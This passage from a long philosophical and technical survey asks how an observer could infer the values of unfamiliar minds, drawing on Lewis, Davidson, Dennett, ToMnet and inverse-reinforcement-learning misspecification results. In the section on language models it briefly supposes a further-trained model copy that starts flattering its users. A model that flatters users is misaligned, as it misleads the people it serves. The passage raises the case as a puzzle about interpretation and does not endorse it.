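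Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they leave out competing theories and much of the neuroscience. Their evidence covers only mammals, so it doesn't establish whether a bee or an octopus has matching parts. Similar chemistry would not be enough to establish this. Fruit flies also learn with the help of dopamine, but some of their dopamine neurons signal reward and others signal punishment, so finding dopamine in an animal's brain doesn't show whether the animal values or dislikes what triggers it. Sarma and Hay propose that researchers eventually infer goals from large collections of videos of humans, other mammals and non-mammals, and compare the results. That would test whether the goals look alike, but the inference would depend on the same assumptions about behaviour that cause the original problem.

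### Wanting and liking

A method based on affect, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something feels, could work on more kinds of mind than one based on a list of mammalian circuits. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) begins with a task in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. Economists' usual definition of preference would imply that these children prefer fewer treats. The researchers didn't report how the children felt, but Sotala presumes they weren't pleased. An observer who could detect their disappointment would have good evidence of what they wanted.

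Sotala's definition of values draws on reinforcement learning, in which reward is what an agent receives now and the value of a situation is the reward it can expect from there on. He suggests that a human value is a concept that groups together situations in which a person has received rewards, and which the person then comes to value for its own sake. The brain may record how good each concept is through the affect attached to it. To extract someone's values, an AI would find what that person experiences as rewarding, map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes.

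Some of his evidence comes from animals. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats deprived of salt start to like it, and to want it even before tasting it in that state. An observer of their brains could therefore find evaluations that change with an animal's needs, as a theory of value requires.

Wanting and liking involve separate brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. An observer who finds both must decide which one shows what a person values. Sotala chooses liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also says that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and that he hasn't considered the neuroscience in depth.

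His definition doesn't clearly settle whether artificial agents have values. He describes a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented situations of similar value as close together even when they looked different on the screen, which is roughly how he expects concepts to work in a brain. The program has values if they are a learned record of expected reward. If values also require affect, it has them only if it feels something, which nobody has shown.

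Reading values from a human brain also requires choosing which part to read. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* traces a person's likes and dislikes to a lifetime of learning from reward signals centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. The essay describes a hypothetical change to that learned record that makes the idea of the moon feel better than justice, friendship or food, and predicts that the person's plans would shift towards the moon. An observer who read the learned record would conclude that this person now values the moon, while one who read the older reward circuits would find no such change.

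### What evolution would lead one to expect

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes to define human values through the theory that explains how they arose. Evolutionary psychology could in principle predict what people value, why they value it, and when their instincts will mislead them in unfamiliar conditions. According to the essay, the result would be an approximate partial ordering rather than a complete utility function. It would be clear about fairness and incest but give little guidance on the geography of Jupiter's moons.

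This is the broadest of the biological proposals because it covers any evolved creature, whatever its body is made of. It would include a human mind copied onto a computer and silicon life that had evolved in the physical world. It puts an AI that people build in the same category as a beaver's dam, a tool with no evolutionary interests of its own. The essay compares a language model just after its initial training to a stage, which doesn't act as if it wanted to survive even though the human characters on it do.

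This may be a reason not to treat machines as members of society, but it doesn't show that machines have no values. The essay itself expresses the hope that people will build an AI that values human well-being and not its own. An observer can't tell from evolutionary theory whether a particular AI has those values, and would need to examine its training, behavior, or internal workings.

Even evolved creatures may not want what spread their ancestors' genes. Sotala points out that no animal can observe how its actions affect its lifetime fitness, so evolution gives it rewards for things that were useful in the past. A person with a sweet tooth wants sugar even when it damages their health. The evolutionary essay correctly calls this behaviour maladaptive, but the person may still enjoy and value the sugar. Evolutionary theory would probably predict that an alien wants to survive, but an observer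 who didn't know its history couldn't tell what it finds sweet.

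## The view that a mind's values are whatever best makes sense of it

Interpretationists hold that having certain beliefs and desires consists in being best interpreted as having them. If the best overall account of everything a crow does and would do includes its wanting a walnut, then the crow wants the walnut, and no further fact about its desires could make that account wrong. Interpretationists therefore disagree with Ku and Sotala, who treat values as something inside a mind that an observer might find or miss.

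Whether this works for other minds depends on what makes an interpretation "best". David Lewis, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the philosophers most associated with the view, give different answers, and some of their standards include many assumptions about people.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines trying to get to know a man called Karl from physical facts alone. The data, which Lewis labels P, are the whole truth about Karl as a physical system. They include his movements, the particles in his brain, his history, and what he would have done in other circumstances. From P, the interpreter has to work out

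- Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in our language;
- the same beliefs and desires, expressed in Karl's language;
- what the sentences of Karl's language mean.

Lewis wants to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the mental ones. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not want different things. He isn't proposing a practical method, so it doesn't matter that no real observer has data like this.

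He proposes six constraints, all taken from what he regards as common sense about people:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given his life |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He takes part in a shared practice of speaking truthfully |
| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give his sentences their meanings |
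| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally reveals his beliefs |
| Triangle | His attitudes are the same whichever language expresses them |

Lewis prefers to begin with Charity and Rationalization, treating Karl's speech as just more behaviour, and to work out what Karl's sentences mean afterwards. This order suits animals because the other four constraints are about language, so an interpreter of a crow would have only Charity and Rationalization to work with.

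Philosophers often class Lewis as an interpretationist, but Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, considers this a misunderstanding. On Elliott's reading of Lewis, beliefs and desires are inner states that play certain causal roles, and interpretation labels them much as we use numbers to label temperatures. The labels must still satisfy the constraints, so the problem of choosing good ones remains.

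### Davidson's charity and Dennett's stance

Davidson starts with speech. His interpreter knows which sentences a speaker, Karl, accepts as true, and has to work out at the same time what Karl believes and what the sentences mean. Suppose Karl shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears. He may be warning people about a lion, or the word may mean "zebra" and he may keep mistaking lions for zebras. Davidson chooses the first reading because it makes Karl right. His principle of charity is to look for an interpretation on which Karl is consistent, believes truths and loves the good, all by the interpreter's standards.

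According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Davidson thinks that something counts as a mind only if it meets certain standards of rationality. He therefore treats the assumption that others are rational as more than politeness or a useful first guess. He also argued that a creature without language has no beliefs, so his theory doesn't extend to crows or worms.

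Dennett's version covers far more. He points out that one can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, from its program, or by assuming that it wants to win and will make the best move it can find. He calls the last approach the *intentional stance*. Anyone who adopts it towards a system

1. treats the system as a rational agent;
2. works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to observe;
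3. works out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as survival and food;
4. predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

Dennett says that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. The system doesn't need language or a brain. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is one attempt to make the method mathematical. The third step is weak for an unfamiliar mind, because an interpreter has a fair idea of what a crow ought to want, but not of what an extraterrestrial or a piece of software should.

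### A saucer of mud

An interpreter can't determine what a subject wants just by finding beliefs and desires that make the subject's behavior rational. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis proves this for a simplified agent that learns from evidence by the rules of probability and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. An interpreter can attribute bizarre desires to such an agent, along with bizarre beliefs that cancel the effects of those desires on its behavior.

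Suppose Karl gives money to a famine appeal and never hears what became of it. Two possible worlds are alike in everything he will ever observe or do. In one, the money feeds a child. In the other, somebody spends it on a saucer of mud. With some invented numbers, two interpretations of Karl look like this:

| Interpretation | Chance he gives to the child being fed | Value he puts on that | Chance he gives to the mud | Value he puts on that | Expected value |
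|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 |
| Perverse | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

If keeping the money is worth 5 to him, both interpretations predict that he will donate. Further evidence can't distinguish them either. If Karl read in a letter that his money had been spent on mud and looked upset, a determined interpreter could say that he had hoped for mud and didn't believe the letter. Lewis shows that an interpreter can always swap worlds like these without changing how well the interpretation fits.

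Armstrong and Mindermann prove a similar result by allowing any planner at all. Lewis assumes a perfectly rational planner and finds the same kind of problem, because the agent's beliefs can vary. So an observer who somehow knew that every agent was perfectly rational would still need a rule about which beliefs and desires are plausible.

Lewis's more sophisticated version of charity is such a rule. It favours attitudes that we would consider reasonable for somebody who has lived the subject's life. Elliott quotes Lewis's remark, from a later essay, that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". By "bedrock" Lewis means a craving for mud for its own sake, as opposed to wanting it for a face mask, which is intelligible.

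*New Work* adds that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that share them really are alike. Green is more natural than "grue", an invented term that applies, roughly, to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. A desire to live a long time is more natural than a desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live an even number of weeks. An interpreter should attribute the more natural content unless something counts against it, so a person can have the less natural desire only if something they say or do fits badly with the more natural one.

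Lewis insists that this is part of what it means for a state to have content, not a discovery about human psychology, so it would apply to an alien as much as to Karl. It also fills a gap in the argument about simplicity, where the results depended on the language the observer used to measure complexity. If there are natural properties and we can tell which they are, they would provide a privileged language.

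But naturalness doesn't rule out the perverse reading of Karl, which is no more gerrymandered than the ordinary one. Being a saucer of mud is about as natural a property as being a cup of coffee. Ruling that reading out takes a view about what is worth wanting, and that view comes from people, while another kind of mind, such as an earthworm's, might have excellent reasons to want mud.

Even with all these constraints, an interpreter may not get a single answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a tradition, beginning with W. V. Quine, which holds that no interpretation is ever uniquely correct. Lewis partly agrees. He thinks several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation satisfies every constraint, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refuses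 to accept that two quite different interpretations could both be perfect. If somebody proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and it is hard to see what evidence could make him give it up.

### Rational, or like us?

"What he ought to want" could mean what it would be rational for Karl to want or what we would want in his place. Philosophers who favour the second reading often speak of a principle of humanity instead of charity. They would attribute a mistake to Karl if most people in his position would make it.

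Lewis's 1974 version mostly requires Karl to be similar to us. There must be a method of learning that would lead from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. There must also be a common set of basic values that would produce our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his beliefs. Both requirements need to hold only approximately, since Karl's upbringing may, for example, have taught him to like raw eel.

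A gambler who keeps losing is a good case for interpreting others by assuming they are similar to us. If we choose the values that make him most rational, we conclude that he wants to be in the casino, just as we would using a simple score. Someone who has felt temptation would say that he wants to keep his money but gives in.

Maximising similarity between subject and interpreter is a better guide than maximising rationality when the subject resembles the interpreter. It gets worse as subjects become stranger. Suppose an alien fills saucers with mud every morning and lines them up in its house. An interpreter who maximises rationality can say that the alien likes mud in saucers. One who maximises similarity looks for a motive a person could have, and may decide that the alien thinks the mud is medicine. If the alien simply likes mud, the second interpreter will wrongly conclude that it wants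 medicine.

Requiring a subject to resemble its interpreter also threatens to make the subject's desires depend on who is interpreting. Humans and aliens would each find Karl somewhat like themselves, and they can't both be right. Lewis can answer that our common-sense psychology defines the word "desire", so an alien who used different constraints would be describing something other than Karl's desires. That settles what Karl wants, but it also makes our psychology the standard for what counts as a desire, even for the alien.

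Elliott's reading makes this less worrying. He argues that Lewis demands only modest rationality, and that the principles about which desires are reasonable mainly decide between interpretations that fit equally well. On this reading, if a desire for mud fits the alien's behaviour clearly better than a desire for medicine, the alien likes mud.

Other critics doubt that charity helps with interpretation. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that Lewis's two main principles, understood in one way, add nothing to the data because anything Karl did would confirm them. This is a fair objection to Rationalization on its own, as the famine example shows. It has less force against the presumption that people don't crave mud, because that presumption counts against some interpretations whatever Karl does.

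### Could a mind be wholly alien?

Davidson argued in the 1970s that the idea of a completely alien scheme of thought makes no sense. Explorers who met beings that made complicated noises could translate the noises only by finding many beliefs that they shared with the beings. If they succeeded, the beings' way of thinking wouldn't be completely alien. If they couldn't translate anything, they would have no grounds for calling the noises speech or the beings thinkers. Either way, nobody could have good reason to say that they had found a mind with nothing in common with ours.

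The second half of the argument is doubtful. Thomas Nagel replied by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They couldn't interpret a physicist's theories, but the physicist would still have them, so a failure to interpret may be due to the interpreter. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, attacks the principle of charity that the argument relies on. He says that if Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he considers absurd.

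Even if Davidson is right, his argument is about minds that differ from ours completely, and value extraction can fail when the differences are much smaller. An alien could agree with us about stones, arithmetic and the weather and still value something we don't, such as mud. Armstrong's alien visitor understood what people said but still misread them.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

If interpretationists consider only the creature that hates red fruit but always takes it, they can say that Kosoy's formula gets its values right. In their view, the creature doesn't really hate red fruit if the hatred never shows in anything it does or would do.

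Lewis thought that answer was too quick. *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) describes a madman who has the brain state that is pain in other people, but in him it causes thoughts about mathematics and finger-snapping, and he does nothing to avoid it. It also describes a Martian who reacts to injury much as we do but has a hydraulic system instead of neurons. Lewis wants to say that both are in pain, so he proposes that a state is pain if it plays the role of pain in the relevant population, even if it plays a different role in one unusual member.

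*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) applies the same idea to beliefs and desires. Lewis compares Karl to a defective machine among mass-produced calculators in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number. In the defective machine that state has abnormal effects, but we would still say that the machine has stored the number. Karl might likewise desire fame because he is in the state that is a desire for fame in other humans, although nothing about him in isolation suggests it.

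The creature with the red fruit could then really be self-defeating. If most of its species have a state that makes them avoid red things, and this creature has the same state but a fault makes it take red fruit, then it hates the fruit it takes. But if the whole species took red fruit, the state would not be hatred, because Lewis holds that such failures must be exceptional. A whole species therefore cannot be self-defeating. An observer who accepted this could apply a score like Kosoy's to the species and use the result to correct its interpretation of an unusual member.

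An individual that belongs to no population cannot act against its desires as consistently as a member of a population can. Lewis says that if Karl were unique, it would be right to interpret him on his own. The interpreter would still consider Karl at other times and as he might have been, so a unique alien could sometimes act against its desires. But if it acted against them all its life, and would have done so in any circumstances, they would not be its desires.

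It may also be unclear which population counts. Karl belongs to his family, to humanity and to the mammals, and these populations might support different interpretations of him. Lewis accepts that Karl's desires would then be partly indeterminate. One could attribute to him only the desires that all the interpretations share or, more daringly, every desire that appears in any of them.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), objects that on this theory killing other people could change whether somebody is in pain. Suppose a state plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in one man and a few others. He is in pain as long as the majority exists. Killing the majority could turn the same state into hunger, although nothing inside him had changed. Lewis also counts people as they might have been, which may soften the objection, since killing people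 doesn't remove the possible ones. But Lewis admits that his theory makes a person's mental states depend to a limited extent on other people, and calls it a compromise.

### What a language model wants

Language models raise the question of which behaviour an interpreter should explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that models only pass on what people have written, as a library does. They argue that this view has difficulty explaining how models can use new names for new things, since no human author gave those names their reference. This would be easier to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists can accept that models have these attitudes, provided that attributing them explains the models' behaviour well, without claiming that models are conscious.

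Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. Before agreeing, an interpretationist would want to know how well intentions explain the models' outputs. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, similarly focuses on reasons. People ask questions because they want to know something and think the listener may be able to tell them, so one can ask whether a model's replies have reasons of this sort.

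In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein test for beliefs, desires and intentions by looking at internal representations and dispositions to act. They find the case for representations fairly strong and the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. The difference matters for values because a system could represent a great deal about the world without being disposed to bring anything about.

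An interpreter could suppose that a chat assistant wants to predict the next word, that it wants to help the user, or that it wants nothing of its own and plays whatever character the conversation calls for. A single helpful answer fits all three interpretations. Changing the assistant's instructions can help distinguish them, since a stable wish to help should survive a change of character and one that belongs only to the character might not. Lewis's preferred method is awkward to apply here because it treats speech as only one kind of behaviour, and a chat assistant does almost nothing else. An interpreter has more evidence about a model that also runs software or spends money.

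It is harder to say which population a language model belongs to. Two copies of a model are identical, but models from different companies may share few internal states, and no model shares its hardware with the people whose writing it learned from. Suppose engineers train one copy a little further and it starts flattering its users. It might be a defective machine that still wants to be honest if we compare it with the other copies, but it is a new kind of machine that wants to flatter if we consider it on its own. Lewis's theory can't be used to choose between these descriptions until somebody decides which population is the relevant one.

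## The view that reading minds can be learned from examples

People learn to read each other without a list of rules, and a machine might learn to do the same from examples of minds whose values are already clear. Perhaps, then, nobody needs to write down rules like Lewis's six constraints on interpretation or Ku's criteria for choosing a decision algorithm.

One version of this proposal trains a system on many agents whose goals the builders know and then applies it to a new agent. Another version first learns to predict a mind's behaviour without labels, then uses labelled examples to learn which of the patterns it found count as wanting. In experiments, the first version works well on new individuals of a familiar kind, but its results on unfamiliar kinds range from good to useless. Both versions also need labels that nobody has for a new kind of natural mind.

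### Practising on other agents

In one forum discussion, a participant proposed training an AI in a virtual environment until it had a general ability to learn what other agents value, before introducing it to people. Another participant objected that the learner "might not generalize to the human-value-learning case". The proposer hoped that a learner that had passed tests on many different agents would "be able to learn human goals as well". Humans are the unfamiliar kind of mind here, and the proposer gives no reason why practice on artificial agents should prepare a system for them.

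A reply in the forum thread *alignment and deep learning* adds that people make mistakes, so a system must learn an "irrationality model" as well as a utility function. The training examples would then have to include agents that make mistakes, and such examples are much harder to produce.

### Three species in a grid

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) described an early system of this type, ToMnet, in *Machine Theory of Mind*. One network summarises an agent's character from its past behaviour, a second summarises its current state of mind from its latest actions, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

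In the main experiment, the agents were themselves neural networks that moved around small grids, and each preferred one of four objects. They came in three species: blind agents, agents that could see nearby squares but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents, ten for each combination of species and preferred object, and tested it on another 120. ToMnet identified a new agent's species from its past behaviour. It also distinguished two groups of sighted agents without memory, which followed walls in opposite directions.

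ToMnet also learned something about false beliefs. In some episodes the objects swapped places, and ToMnet received the whole grid as input even when the agent could see only part of it. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would tend to keep heading for an object's old location. It did this even when its training had included no swaps, so it must have learned from ordinary behaviour that agents act on what they have seen.

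However, the 120 test agents belonged to the same three species as the training agents and differed only in the random seeds used to train them. A simpler experiment in the same paper did change the species. Each agent moved at random with fixed probabilities, and the species differed in how lopsided those probabilities were. A ToMnet trained on one species made worse predictions about the others. Training on a mixture of species prevented this, but only for species in the mixture.

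The blind agents also show that a builder's label can be doubtful. The researchers labelled each blind agent as preferring a particular object because they had rewarded that object. But the agent couldn't see any objects, its behaviour never revealed the preference, and ToMnet's estimate of its preferences stayed at the default, so it isn't obvious that the agent wanted the object at all.

### Learning the biases and the goal together

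ToMnet mainly predicts behaviour, and an observer still has to work out what the agent wants from ToMnet's summaries. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to recover the reward function itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, which reports the grid-world experiments that Shah described to Filan. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planner, which turns a map and a reward function into a policy. They then worked backwards from an observed policy to the reward function that would have produced it.

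They simulated twelve kinds of agent on 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also chose with Boltzmann noise. The researchers scored each method by planning with the inferred rewards and measuring the result as a percentage of the best possible total. With 8,000 demonstrations from each kind of agent, the averages were:

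- 89.5 per cent when the network knew the true rewards for 7,000 of them;
- 86.4 per cent when it knew none, but had started as an imitation of an optimal agent;
- 2.6 per cent when it knew none and had no such start.

The third method nevertheless predicted behaviour best, getting 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves right in grids with rearranged walls, against 62 and 64 per cent for the other two. Its planner and rewards together fitted the behaviour well even though the rewards were wrong. The paper reports the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve kinds of agent, which may be an error. But a variant that trained the planner and the rewards alternately did no better, with an average of −3.9.

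Shah and colleagues also trained networks on purely optimal or purely Boltzmann agents and applied them to the other kinds. They meant this to represent the usual practice of assuming a planner, but it also tests how well a learned planner transfers to a kind of agent that was absent from its training:

| Agents the network learned from | Optimal agent | Boltzmann agent | Noisy agent prone to temptation | Noisy overconfident agent |
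|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 | 7.0 |
| Boltzmann | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 84.1 |
| Same kind as the one tested | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 | 79.2 |

A network trained only on flawless agents was almost useless on the Boltzmann agents and the noisy overconfident ones. It earned about half the possible reward on the noisy agents prone to temptation and did well on some other noisy agents that the table leaves out. A network trained on noisy agents did fairly well on all four kinds, and on the overconfident agents it beat the network trained on them. So transfer is possible, and broad training seems to help. But an observer who didn't know how the new agent planned could not have predicted whether a network would earn 84 per cent or 7 per cent of the possible reward.

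The researchers are more pessimistic about the whole approach, because the neural network planned poorly. Replacing it with an exact planning algorithm raised the score on the optimal agent to 98.1 per cent. But the exact algorithm scored only 8.7 per cent on the Boltzmann agent, and its average over all twelve kinds of agent was 71.9 per cent, well below the learned planners.

### New individuals and new kinds

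Later work has made the learning more accurate. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without modelling the planner. One network compresses a set of observed behaviours into a description of the task, and another uses that description to predict the reward in a given situation. They train both on behaviour with known rewards. The method scores close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, so the earlier weak results there seem to have been due to the tools used.

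Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, their method makes the best inference that the behaviour allows. It works for gestures as well as attempts to reach a goal, and it doesn't require knowing how the agents turn rewards into behaviour. But the proof assumes that the agents at deployment behave the same way as those in training.

Suppose the training set for the creatures that choose between sugar and salt contains 90 ordinary creatures and 10 contrary ones, which choose what they dislike, and half of each group like sugar. Then 50 creatures choose sugar, of which 45 are ordinary sugar-lovers and 5 are contrary salt-lovers. An ideal learner will conclude that a new creature that chooses sugar has a 90 per cent chance of liking it. This figure comes from the mix of creatures in the training set, which serves as Armstrong and Mindermann's P(p),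 the prior probability of each planner. Whoever assembled the examples therefore made an assumption without writing it down. If the new creature belongs to a species in which most are contrary, the learner will still be 90 per cent confident that it likes sugar, when it probably doesn't.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) build on ToMnet with a system that explicitly estimates an agent's preferences and beliefs. They simulated pedestrians who each walked to one of 24 places and wrongly believed that some of the places were closed. They trained the system on 15 pedestrians and tested it on new ones with independently drawn preferences. After seeing a whole route, it identified the right destination about as often for the new pedestrians (56.9 per cent) as for the familiar ones (55.6 per cent). But the new pedestrians came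 from the same simulator and, like those in the training set, picked a type of activity, chose a place they thought was open and took a nearly shortest path to it.

The system was much worse at inferring pedestrians' beliefs than at predicting their destinations. When it tried to identify the places a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, its F1 score, which combines how many it found with how often it was right, was only 33 per cent. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point, so a designer who looked only at those predictions would hardly notice whether the system had the beliefs right.

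Other recent work needs different information in advance. According to *MetaMind* (2026), most earlier theory-of-mind learners have to know things like the number and roles of the agents, so they can't deal with new partners without further training. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of the values that matter in a setting. Its method learns what each value means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it. The paper tests the method on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. To apply the method to an octopus, someone would first have to work out which values belong on the list.

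### Pointing at examples of wanting

The second version of the proposal doesn't need a training set of artificial agents. Its defender in one forum discussion imagines a new factory worker who shadows a colleague. Sometimes the colleague says that the big machine is "flooping" and hits it. The worker gradually learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and often has a loose belt, although in some cases neither of them could say whether the machine is flooping. Aliens who already had a good predictive model of humans could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way. They could then learn "wants to be accepted", and after learning enough such concepts they would have the general concept of wanting.

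The defender says this doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the aliens are learning a loose category with unclear edges, not fitting people to a planner and a reward function. That seems right. The defender adds that the learner's own way of generalising matters less as the number of labels grows, and that with an astronomical number the learner could look up the answer.

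However, a lookup table for humans contains nothing about crows. A learner that has seen thousands of labelled cases of people wanting things may have learned that a want is whatever steers a creature's behaviour towards an outcome, or whatever a creature would feel disappointed not to get. The two concepts might give the same answer for nearly every human example but different answers for a nematode, and more human examples would do little to show which concept it had learned.

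*Alignment By Default* considers whether a sufficiently powerful system that learns without labels would learn human values by itself. The essay estimates a roughly 10 per cent chance that AI would be aligned with people if developers continued on their present course. Such a system would learn from data about humans, so its success would not show that it could learn the values of other kinds of mind.

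### Inferring values from other values

Even for humans, examples don't cover every outcome. De Font-Reaulx argues that statistical learning will fail for outcomes without precedents, which is one reason he would infer some of a person's values from their other values. For example, he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

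His formula for the value V of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), where the sum runs over every outcome x that o affects.

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The simple version of Impact that he gives can be rearranged as

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o)),

where the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who values vaccination only because it helps her avoid the flu. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 100 to her, and she believes that the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 80 to 95 per cent. Then vaccination is worth 100 × 0.15 = 15. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

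The formula should apply to any agent that has basic values, has beliefs about what leads to what, and values means according to how much they serve those basic values, because nothing in it is specific to humans. A crow that hides food for the winter may be such an agent, and an alien engineer almost certainly would be. An animal that acts on fixed instincts might not be, because it may value neither the means nor the end.

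De Font-Reaulx's evidence for the structure comes from humans, though. He cites how easily people predict what strangers want, and studies in cognitive neuroscience that explain motivation as a calculation of expected value. The scorpion example also relies on the cousin being human, which lets him guess the cousin's basic values. The formula gives no way to work out r(o) for a creature whose basic values are unknown. An alien that wants to survive and thinks scorpions are deadly will probably want them out of its bedroom, but the same formula implies that an alien that values being stung will want them in.

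### Where the labels come from

In the experiments above, researchers knew the right answers because they had built the agents. In the flooping proposal, the labels come from people judging people. Neither source is available for a natural mind of a new kind, such as a crow's, because nobody built it and people's judgements about it are what an observer would want to check.

An experimenter can partly get round this by creating a want. The salt-deprived rats that Sotala describes came to want salt, so a researcher could label a deprived rat's behaviour as salt-seeking with some confidence. This assumes that deprivation makes an animal want what it lacks. It also works only for needs that biologists know how to manipulate, and they would not know what to withhold from an extraterrestrial.

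Artificial minds have builders, but a builder knows only what the training rewarded. The blind agents show that this may not determine what the agent wants.

Doering and colleagues acknowledge the problem for real people, whose movements come with no record of their true beliefs and desires. Without such a record, they say, nobody can tell whether a model has inferred a mental state or only learned something that correlates with it in behaviour. They suggest checking against proxies. For people, a proxy could be what they say they wanted, but choosing one for a crow would again require an assumption about how a crow shows what it wants.

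## How far inferred values go wrong when the model of the mind is wrong

Every model of how a mind turns values into behaviour is partly wrong, or "misspecified", whether a person wrote it or a network learned it from examples. If small errors in the model led only to small errors in the inferred values, a method tuned to people could also work on minds that resemble ours. Formal results show that some wrong models do no harm, while others match the agent's behaviour very closely and still produce badly wrong values.

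### A creature that discounts differently

Suppose a creature uses a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount A of food arriving in D days is worth A/(1 + D). Offered 10 now or 15 tomorrow, it takes the 10, because 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5. Offered 10 in ten days or 15 in eleven, it takes the 15, because the 15 is worth 1.25 and the 10 is worth only 0.91.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting multiplies the value by a constant factor γ for each day of delay. The first choice requires 10 to be more than 15γ, so γ must be below two thirds, but the second requires γ to be above two thirds. No value of γ fits both, so the observer has to explain one of the choices another way.

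One option is noise. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and fits both γ and the sensitivity β, the best fit is a very impatient creature that hardly cares about anything ten days away. The model then treats the second choice as a coin toss, even though the creature makes it the same way every time. Another option is to keep a patient γ of 0.9 and add a bonus of more than 3.5 for eating straight after choosing. The three accounts disagree about how much the creature values its future:

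| Account of the creature | What 15 in eleven days is worth today |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting (the truth) | 1.25 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5, with noise | 0.007 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9, with a bonus for immediacy | 4.7 |

An assistant that relied on the second row would trade away the creature's 15 for only 0.01 now. One that relied on the third would refuse to trade the 15 for 4 tomorrow, though the creature would welcome that trade.

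The observer may get no warning that the model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a standard noisy model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. One can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the creature that picks sugar 88 per cent of the time, this gives −0.13 for sugar and −2.12 for salt, a gap of about 2. The same method would return a reward function for a nematode or a faulty thermostat, with no guarantee that it is the agent's own.

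### Which errors do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. The observer assumes the agent uses one planner, f, but the agent uses another, g. With unlimited data, the observer sees the agent's policy g(R), where R is the agent's true reward function, and returns some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R).

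The error is harmless if R′ always agrees with R in the respects that matter. Skalse and Abate use two standards of agreement. The weaker one requires R′ and R to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is correct |
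| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent gives every action some chance and the best action the highest | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a weighted bonus for unpredictability) | No simple description | A wrong weight only |

The Boltzmann row is encouraging for using the method on other minds. Suppose a crow picks walnuts 60 per cent of the time, bread 25 per cent and peanuts 15 per cent. It likes walnuts best and peanuts second, but often fails to spot the peanuts. Its mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula, but an observer who assumes that formula will still correctly infer that it likes walnuts best. The observer will also wrongly rank bread above peanuts, which matters when there are no walnuts.

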